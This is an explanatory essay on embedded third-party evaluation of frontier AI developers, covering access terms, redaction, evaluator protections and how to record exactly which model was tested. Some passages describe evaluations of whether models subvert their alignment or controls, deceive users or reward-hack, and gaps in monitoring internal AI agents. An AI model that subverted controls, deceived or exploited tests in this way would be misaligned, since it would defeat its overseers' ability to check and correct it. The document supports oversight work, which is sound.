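### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets or let in attackers. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list seven security risks, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. An outsider with access might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. Someone might also expose information by accident, have a password stolen, or keep access after the evaluation has ended. Although Google, itself a developer, supported the project, they argue for controlled access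 and complain that evaluators often lack the information they need.

Some of these risks are technical. Charnock and colleagues explain that people can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Guarding against these risks takes up company staff's time.

Other industries handle similar problems with accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. These controls are easier to apply when the evaluator is embedded and can work in the developer's office on the developer's computers. The security case against deep access is therefore weaker than it used to be. But an embedded evaluator also learns many more secrets, which gives the developer more reason to control what the evaluator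 publishes.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft that call for embedding outside organisations.

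"Employee-like access" has no agreed definition. An employee of a large company can't open every file, but can usually message colleagues, follow internal discussions and come across documents that nobody thought to mention. An evaluator with a fixed list of files can mostly check only what the company put on the list, while one with an employee's freedom could notice problems it didn't know to ask about.

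The White House Accord on Super Intelligence seems to require less. As Anthropic describes it, a company could arguably comply by arranging one round of black-box tests with any outside evaluator.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges is right about authority. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR can't order the company to do anything and has to leave if the company tells it to. But METR can tell the public and the government things they wouldn't otherwise know, and its first reports from inside Anthropic suggest that this is very valuable.

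### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR access similar to that of an Anthropic employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

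METR published two reports on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of the company's research. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private report's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested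 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. Nobody could have discovered the difference by testing a model. METR found it because it had both versions of the report, and readers learned about it because METR could publish the comparison.

Much of the other evidence stayed private. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers could have relied on a summary if all the evidence had supported the same conclusion, but METR had to make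 difficult judgements that outsiders can't check.

An earlier exercise had fewer problems of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. None of the redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except in cases that the report pointed out. As evaluators learn more about how a company does its research, more of their best evidence may be trade secrets. But this is only a guess, because the two exercises covered different questions.

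### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the details.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control.
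2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). It can set its own priorities within that run and will receive samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the company's monitors.

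Goodfire studies how models work internally and will use its own tools to help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Good contract work could still make the models safer, but it gives the public less reason to trust OpenAI's claims about them than independent evaluation would.

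Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Critics soon compared these pilots with Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots."

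OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees whom the company hasn't approved in advance. The lack of standards is a good reason to start small, but there were none in September either, when Altman made the larger promise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The pilots do seem to fit the Accord much better than they fit the promise.

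### Transluce's terms

Transluce published its terms before starting work, which makes it the best example of what such an agreement contains.

Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a workspace. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. OpenAI approves the people who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

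Those people can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the raw chains of thought. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments that a given activity is safe enough. They can run some of their own tests and request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse.

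This access rates unevenly on the January taxonomy. Six weeks inside the company falls in the longest category, and the information provided goes well beyond AL1. But the published terms mention no activations or further training, so access to the models themselves appears to be black-box, with reasoning text. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models.

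Suppose Transluce found that a released model deceived its users in 1% of test conversations, while an internal model did so in 8%. The public report could include only the 1% figure. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive both figures and could press the company to act, but a government, a competitor or a customer could not know that the 8% figure existed. This restriction is especially unfortunate because the internal model may be a preview of the company's next release.

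If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises this with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or go directly to the committee. This is better than having to rely on the managers whose work it is reviewing. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so it can't fully replace an outside referee.

The main published terms compare as follows:

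| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI provides tools and computing | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| People | Six | Six | OpenAI approves each person |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited by agreed rules | Limited; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
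| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| Internal AI use | METR has published conclusions about it | One report will cover it | No public results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | The conditions of the work, and how redactions affected its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

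OpenAI seems to have given different evaluators different terms. Apollo's contract explicitly protects unfavourable findings, and Apollo can report on internal deployment. Now that these terms are public, other evaluators could ask for the same ones.

### The right to report the limits

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "meta-transparency" to mean an evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes this right as an essential part of the pilot. It lets an evaluator tell readers what it asked for and didn't get, even if it can't describe the missing material.

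This is a big change from the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, which defined confidential information to include both any results from unreleased models and the terms of the contract. A tester under such a contract could have needed permission even to describe its publication restrictions.

Suppose an evaluator asks a company for the transcripts of 20 training runs, receives three, and finds no problems in them. If the evaluator can publish only that result, readers won't know that it saw 15% of what it asked for, or that the company chose which transcripts to share. If it can also report the refusal, the company has a reason to share more, because each refusal makes a good result less convincing.

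Apollo also has unusual rules about publishing what it learns in conversations. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and it is easier to hold a company to a formal statement. But it works well only if Apollo can get the logs. Otherwise OpenAI can keep an embarrassing fact out of the report by declining to confirm it.

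Apollo has already used its right to talk about the limits. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

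If Meinke's description is right, the pilot could still disprove some of the four claims but could hardly confirm them. A single reward for subverting control, in any part of training, would refute the first claim, but finding none in one part of one model's training would not rule one out elsewhere. Apollo's complaint is therefore useful even before there are any results, because readers will know how to interpret a reassuring report if one appears.

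The right to complain doesn't guarantee access, however. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A company that doesn't mind some bad publicity could accept a public list of refusals every year and change nothing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI and legal protection

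Evaluators depend on what employees are willing to tell them. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

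Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what rules applied. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a real rule while doing something useful for safety. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. An engineer who isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to say nothing. Companies could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules about what they can share with embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

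Evaluators also need protection. A client could sue an evaluator for breach of contract if it publishes something the client wanted to redact. Even a weak lawsuit could be very expensive for a small nonprofit. Whistleblower laws often cover a company's own employees, but may not cover someone who works at the company while employed by an outside nonprofit.

The open letter asks companies not to retaliate, but that promise doesn't help much if a company decides to break it. The FRONTIER Act's legal shield wouldn't solve this either, since it concerns lawsuits over a catastrophe, not a client's claim that an evaluator revealed its secrets. A narrow law might be enough if it canceled any contract term that stops an evaluator from reporting a serious danger to a government agency, while still letting companies protect trade secrets from the public. Evaluators could then report their most worrying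 findings to the agency without risking a lawsuit.

### Who should control publication

Developers give three main reasons for reviewing reports before publication, and each is good for some findings and poor for others.

The first is security. A prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen shouldn't appear in a public report. But an evaluator can usually leave out the prompt and still report that the safeguard failed in 30 of 100 attempts. Security therefore justifies removing instructions and technical details much more often than it justifies removing results.

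Trade secrets are a harder case. Anthropic has a safety reason as well as a commercial one for its redactions, because a research method that speeds up one laboratory could speed up all of them. But Amodei has argued that the industry should slow down because AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI. The public and governments need evidence about this acceleration to decide what to do, and it is the evidence that companies have the most reason to keep secret.

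Redaction can also slow safety work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately. Other companies can't copy what works in a company's monitoring if they can't read how it works and where it fails. Evaluators could try to separate details about how a company oversees its AI researchers from details about how it uses them, but describing the oversight will often reveal something about the use.

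The third reason is time to fix faults. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September would give developers time to fix findings before publication. Computer security has a similar custom, in which researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for a finding like METR's about the early warning threshold, because there is nothing to repair and a delay would only keep people from knowing. Any delay should also have a fixed end. One of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a company that releases a model every two months would have released twelve more.

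A company can mislead readers without lying if it redacts adverse findings more readily than favourable ones, even when each redaction has a defensible reason. Suppose an evaluator has five favourable findings and five adverse ones, and all ten contain some confidential information. If the company redacts one favourable finding and three adverse ones, readers see four favourable findings and two adverse ones, though the evidence was evenly balanced.

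It would help if evaluators listed every redaction, with the company's reason and a note on whether the redaction affected the conclusions. If a company had redacted four findings, three of them adverse, readers could then take that into account. In one review of redactions, Anthropic let METR read the original version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) judged the redactions in the public version against four criteria, including their scope.

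The harder problem is who should decide when the evaluator and the company disagree. At present the company usually has the last word on confidential material. Someone outside both organisations would be better, perhaps an official with a security clearance or an arbitrator whom both sides chose before the work began. This person could read the disputed passage and decide whether it would help an attacker or a competitor. The delay would probably be only a few days if the dispute concerned a handful of passages.

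Even with a fair referee, some evidence will stay secret, and readers will have to place some trust in evaluators. Cotra, who writes about METR's work as an insider, thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to form their own views on difficult scientific questions. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, though it didn't include the prompts or code METR used. The November assessment of Anthropic fell well short, because readers had to accept METR's judgement on much of the evidence.

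Evaluators do sometimes publish adverse findings. A METR review published in October 2026, for example, found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. But outsiders can't tell how many findings a company has kept out of public reports unless evaluators have the right to disclose the number.

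## Recording exactly which system was tested

Even with excellent access and full freedom to publish, an evaluator's report is unusable if readers can't tell which system it describes. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure that the access AI companies have promised leads to useful results. Access lets an evaluator make observations, but an observation becomes evidence for a claim only when the evaluator can connect it to a particular system. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and never sees the model deceive anyone, that is evidence about the checkpoint, instructions and tools the evaluator used. If nobody recorded those, customers can't tell whether the finding applies to the product they use, and another evaluator can't repeat the test.

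The tested object is the exact combination of checkpoint, settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards that an evaluator tested. A tested-object record identifies this combination well enough for someone else to tell whether another system is the same. It should also describe how the evaluator ran the test, because the test method is hard to separate from the tested object. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt formats, settings and the test environment as part of what the test measures.

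### Why a model's name does not identify it

The best-known mix-up involves Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released it in April 2025, the company advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. But Meta had sent the leaderboard an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

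Meta had partly disclosed this, because its announcement mentioned an experimental chat version and the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name. But most people saw only "Llama 4 Maverick" and second place, and anyone who chose the model for its position got one that ranked 30 places lower. Meta could have prevented most of the confusion by putting a checkpoint identifier next to the score and stating that the downloadable checkpoint was different.

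Identical weights can get very different scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. The difference came from the software that ran the exam.

### What the record should contain

The most important field is the checkpoint. The best identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two people who calculate the same hash almost certainly have the same file. An evaluator who uses the model over the internet can't calculate the hash and has to ask the developer for it, or at least for the checkpoint's internal name. Without an identifier, readers can't tell whether the developer kept training the model after the test. This will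 matter more as evaluators gain access to models earlier in development, because one model may then have results from several checkpoints that are easy to confuse.

The next details to record are the date and the endpoint, which is the internet address to which the evaluator sends prompts. The company that runs the endpoint may not be the developer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. In it, the network warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A provider might compress the weights, limit how much text the model can read at once, or introduce a bug. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large gap. But Batzner and colleagues found that 98%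 of the results in their public database don't identify the platform that served the model.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or business puts before the user's messages. If it limits every answer to fewer than 100 words, the model may fail a long calculation it could otherwise do, and readers who haven't seen the prompt will blame the model.

Sampling settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and a maximum length, which cuts off long answers. If the maximum is too low, the grader may mark an unfinished answer as wrong. Recording these settings rules out many avoidable differences, but it doesn't make a test exactly repeatable. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how servers batch requests.

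Many models also let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. Evaluators should record this reasoning effort along with the token budget, because UK AISI's cyber test showed how much a larger budget can improve performance. Without the budget, readers can't tell whether a model was unable to do the task or ran out of tokens.

An evaluator can identify the scaffold by its commit hash, which version-control software assigns to each saved version of the code. A scaffold's effect is hard to predict. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. Claude Code was cheaper with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it made one model substantially more accurate and the other less accurate. Readers therefore can't correct for the scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

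Evaluators need to record the model's tools and network access because these can give it ways to cheat. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, points out that an agent that can run code has many more opportunities to find unintended solutions. An agent with internet access might look up the answer. If the record doesn't mention that the internet was on, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects hacking skill or a web search.

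Evaluators should state which safeguards were on, including any filters outside the model. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 200 attempts and the model succeeds in 60 of the remaining 140. The success rate is 30% overall, but 43% among the attempts that got past the filter. A customer might care about the first number, while a government worried about stolen weights would care more about the second.

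The number of attempts can greatly change a result. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each try has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five tries and a 65% chance in ten. All three numbers are correct, so an evaluator has to say how many attempts the model had and whether one success was enough.

Tasks and graders change too, so they need version numbers. Batzner and colleagues describe two programs that calculated Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. On a standard text, one program gave 5.47 and the other 8.79. Both figures were correct, but one was calculated per token and the other per word. When Batzner and colleagues tried to repeat a published test using the original recipe, it selected different questions because an update to the data software had changed the order of the rows.

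The network recommends that evaluators document every elicitation change they try, why they tried it and what effect it had, including the settings they discarded. A failure after two months of skilled work is much better evidence that a system can't do a task than a failure after one afternoon.

The last field records human help. Staff might restart a stuck agent, repair a broken task or give a hint. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 200 attempts but needed a hint in 20 of those, its unaided score is 35%, not 45%.

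Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, since nobody can predict every field that will matter. When Batzner and colleagues compared old and new runs of the same tests, they found that one model had originally scored zero because its answers were blank. Something had apparently gone wrong when the server returned the answers, so the score didn't necessarily reflect the model's ability. The problem was visible only in the logs.

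### When an old result still applies

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator specified. If the developer releases a new version, someone should review the finding. This is a safe default, but developers change their products too often for anyone to retest everything after each change.

Findings that a model can do something are more robust than findings that it can't. If a model has broken into a network once, it will still have that ability when someone gives it better tools. But any improvement to the prompt, scaffold or budget might overturn a finding that the model can't break in. Small changes in the instructions can also affect findings about how a model tends to behave.

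Suppose a company keeps the same weights but writes a new system prompt. An earlier finding of dangerous ability still applies to the weights, and also to the product if users can replace the system prompt or get the model to ignore it. But an evaluator who measured how often the model deceived users, or someone else, should measure this again, because the company may have changed the prompt to affect that behaviour.

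It is less clear what to do about compressed weights. To save money, a provider may store each weight with 4 bits instead of 16 and keep selling the model under the same name. The compressed file has a different hash, and the model's outputs often differ measurably. Compression usually makes a model slightly weaker, so a finding that the original lacked some ability probably still holds. But compression could also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so the provider should test refusals again. To recheck ability, it may be enough to repeat a random sample of the tasks and see whether the score is close to the old one.

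Some products use more than one model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025, a router sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasoned for longer. Suppose the fast model in a product like this succeeds at 20% of hacking tasks and the slow one at 70%. If the router sends 80% of tasks to the fast model, the product scores 30%. If the company later changes the split to half and half, the score rises to 45%, even though neither model has changed. A hacker who learns how to trigger the slow model gets 70% either way. Because the product's score applies only while the routing stays the same, evaluators should test each model separately and log which one answered each request.

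When an evaluator tests a model without safeguards, the result applies to someone who has stolen the weights or got past every filter. It doesn't apply to the public product, which might help with far fewer attacks. Reporting the unprotected score as the product's score exaggerates the immediate danger, but reporting only the protected score leaves out what would happen if the safeguards failed. If the company later weakens its safeguards, the unprotected score becomes more relevant to the product, even if nobody repeats the test.

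If a model succeeded at a task, that result still holds when the compute budget grows, but a model that failed with 10 million tokens might succeed with 100 million. A drop in token prices can also make a negative result out of date. At $2 per million tokens, $200 buys 100 million. If the price fell by 90%, the same $200 would buy a billion, and a test that had covered everything an ordinary criminal could afford would no longer do so.

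Staufer, Yang and colleagues suggest in *Audit Cards* (2025) that evaluators state in advance what would make a finding obsolete, such as substantial extra training, a new component or a new setting. This seems much better than waiting for a change and letting the developer decide whether it was important.

### Checking what an endpoint serves

Even a careful evaluator can record the wrong model if the provider serves something other than what it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect this from a model's answers alone. The researchers studied companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Anyone could download the original weights, so they could compare each company's answers with those of the original model.

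The test works like this:

1. Give the original model and the endpoint the same prompts, and collect several answers to each. In their simulations, the researchers used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and about ten answers per prompt.
2. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
3. Calculate the average similarity between pairs of answers from the original (S₁), between pairs from the endpoint (S₂), and between one answer from each (S₁₂). The distance between the two systems is

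S₁ + S₂ − 2 × S₁₂.

4. Work out how large this distance would be by chance if both sets of answers came from the same model. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the chance results, conclude that the endpoint is different.

Suppose two answers from the original model match in 12 positions on average, two answers from the endpoint match in 14, and an answer from the original matches an answer from the endpoint in 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the endpoint were serving the original model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

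In the simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (subtle changes to a model's text that let the provider recognise it later). Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. The test was much worse at detecting mild compression to 16 bits, but it detected further training on only 1,000 examples more than half the time.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some endpoints were further from the original than a different language model would be. The test doesn't show why they differed, and a different answer isn't always a worse one. But a researcher who used one of these endpoints and reported a result for "Llama" would have been partly wrong about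 what they had tested.

Those endpoints are now out of date, but a more recent study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found worse problems with unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. The study found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and examined three closely. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

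Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which sends a model carefully chosen prompts and compares its answers with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed this check and another three gave answers suspiciously far from the official model's. Safety results were unreliable, with some harmfulness scores well below the official model's and others nearly twice as high. The researchers warn that a fingerprint can support a claim about which model is answering but can't prove it, and that an endpoint that passes might later change.

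Evaluators who work directly with a developer don't need these resellers, so the findings matter most for academics who try to check results cheaply. But a developer's own endpoint can change too, and Gao and colleagues' method can also compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. An evaluator could save a few hundred answers to fixed prompts during the test, then send the same prompts to the public model after release. A large difference between the two sets of answers would be a good reason to ask the developer what had changed.

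A small distance would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed. The test misses some differences. For example, a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations probably won't appear in 250 short answers. A dishonest provider could also recognise the prompts and use the genuine model only for those. Fresh prompts would make this harder, but the evaluator would then need new answers from the original model for comparison.

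### Hashes, signatures and secure hardware

A developer can make the record harder to falsify by publishing the checkpoint's hash before testing begins. A regulator that later obtains the released weights can then check whether their hash matches. But a match doesn't prove that the server was running that file during the test. Nor does a different hash prove that the models behave differently, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. A hash also won't help anyone repeat a test on a model that the developer has since retired.

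Signed logs provide some evidence about the test itself. The developer digitally signs each log entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the entry since. If each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain of hashes. This protects an evaluator if the company later denies what its model did, and the company if an evaluator edits a transcript. But a developer could still sign a false entry, such as one attributing an answer to the wrong checkpoint, or stop logging before an embarrassing result.

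Secure hardware can reduce the need to trust the developer. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research on verifying which model a server is running by using trusted execution environments, protected areas inside a chip. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An evaluator can compare the signed hash with the expected one. The evaluator still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection. The signature covers only what the chip measured, so it may not cover a filter on another server, and it doesn't prove that customers get the same model.

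For most tests, a few hundred saved answers and a signed statement of the checkpoint's hash would be a reasonable minimum. An embedded evaluator could add a simple check by watching an engineer load the checkpoint and calculating the hash on the spot. Secure hardware is harder to set up, so it makes more sense when a licence or a major release depends on the result.

### The reporting formats

Several groups have proposed standard formats for different purposes. Staufer and colleagues designed Audit Cards to explain the context of an audit. An audit card records who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also gives the auditors' assumptions, their reasons for choosing their methods, and the limits of the findings.

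The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how evaluators were chosen and paid. Readers could usually learn roughly what the test was, but rarely whether the evaluator was in a position to do it properly.

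Every Eval Ever, a format from Batzner and colleagues, is a database record that software can read. It has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and, optionally, every individual answer. The database can hold conflicting results, such as the two LLaMA scores, along with the details that explain the difference. But the format identifies a model mainly by its developer and name, so it would have helped with Maverick only if the person entering the score had kept the word "Experimental".

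*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with information about benchmarks and models. It shows readers whether someone could rerun a test, how complete the test's documentation is, who reported the score and whether the score is comparable with others. It has a detailed view for researchers and a plain-language one for policymakers.

Eval Factsheets is a questionnaire about a test, covering who made it, what it measures, how it works and how reliable it is. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in developers' reports. It covers how each test relates to a real threat, how the developer elicited the model's abilities and how people perform on the same tasks. NIST AI 800-2, published as a draft in January 2026, gives general advice on automated benchmarks. The international network's guidance builds on it with more detail for third-party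 evaluators, especially on elicitation.

| Format | Main purpose | What it covers best | Main gap for a tested-object record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Explaining an audit's context | Access, resources, conflicts of interest | Exact settings of each run |
| Evaluation Cards | Comparing published results | Missing settings and conflicting scores | Hardware and random seeds |
| Every Eval Ever | Storing results in one database | Settings, metrics, individual answers | Details the original source left out |
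| Eval Factsheets | Describing a test | The test's design and reliability | The particular system tested |
| STREAM | Reporting chemical and biological tests | Threats, elicitation, human comparisons | Tests of other risks |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Advice on automated benchmarks | Test design and settings | A standard form to fill in |
| Network guidance | Advice for third-party evaluators | Version, provider, elicitation, safeguards, logs | Agent tests, which are outside its scope |

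The gap in the network's guidance is unfortunate, because agent tests have the most to record. The network says many of its recommendations apply to them anyway, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a focus of future work. For now, an evaluator could use Every Eval Ever to record the details of each run and attach an audit card explaining access and conflicts of interest, but would still need a checkpoint hash.

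### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to 101,843 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring it. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, every combination lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

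Developers recorded their test settings less completely than third parties did. In 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model and benchmark, developers had filled in none of the basic settings, and third parties had filled in only 16.6% on average.

The benchmarks were also thinly documented. The typical benchmark had roughly three of the 28 fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for (about 11%). For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be random noise, which the threshold does not account for.

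The database probably makes reporting look somewhat worse than it is. Much of its data comes from leaderboards, which may omit a setting that the original paper mentions in an appendix. Some reasoning models also don't let users set a temperature. But these problems can't explain why nearly every result lacks such basic information. Settings reported only in an appendix also aren't much help to readers who want to compare 20 models.

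### Burden, secrecy and cheating

Evaluators may not have time to fill in long forms, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers and researchers have never widely adopted this kind of documentation when they had to complete it by hand. Software can fill in most of the fields, because the programs that run tests already have the settings, the time and the version of the code. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for three common programs and accept incomplete records, so an old result with five known fields can still go into the database.

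Keeping records also saves money later. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the results in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding expensive agent tests. The network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. It would make sense to start with details that nobody can recover later, including the checkpoint, the date, the endpoint, the system prompt and the logs. The temperature is less urgent because an evaluator who saves the code can look it up afterwards.

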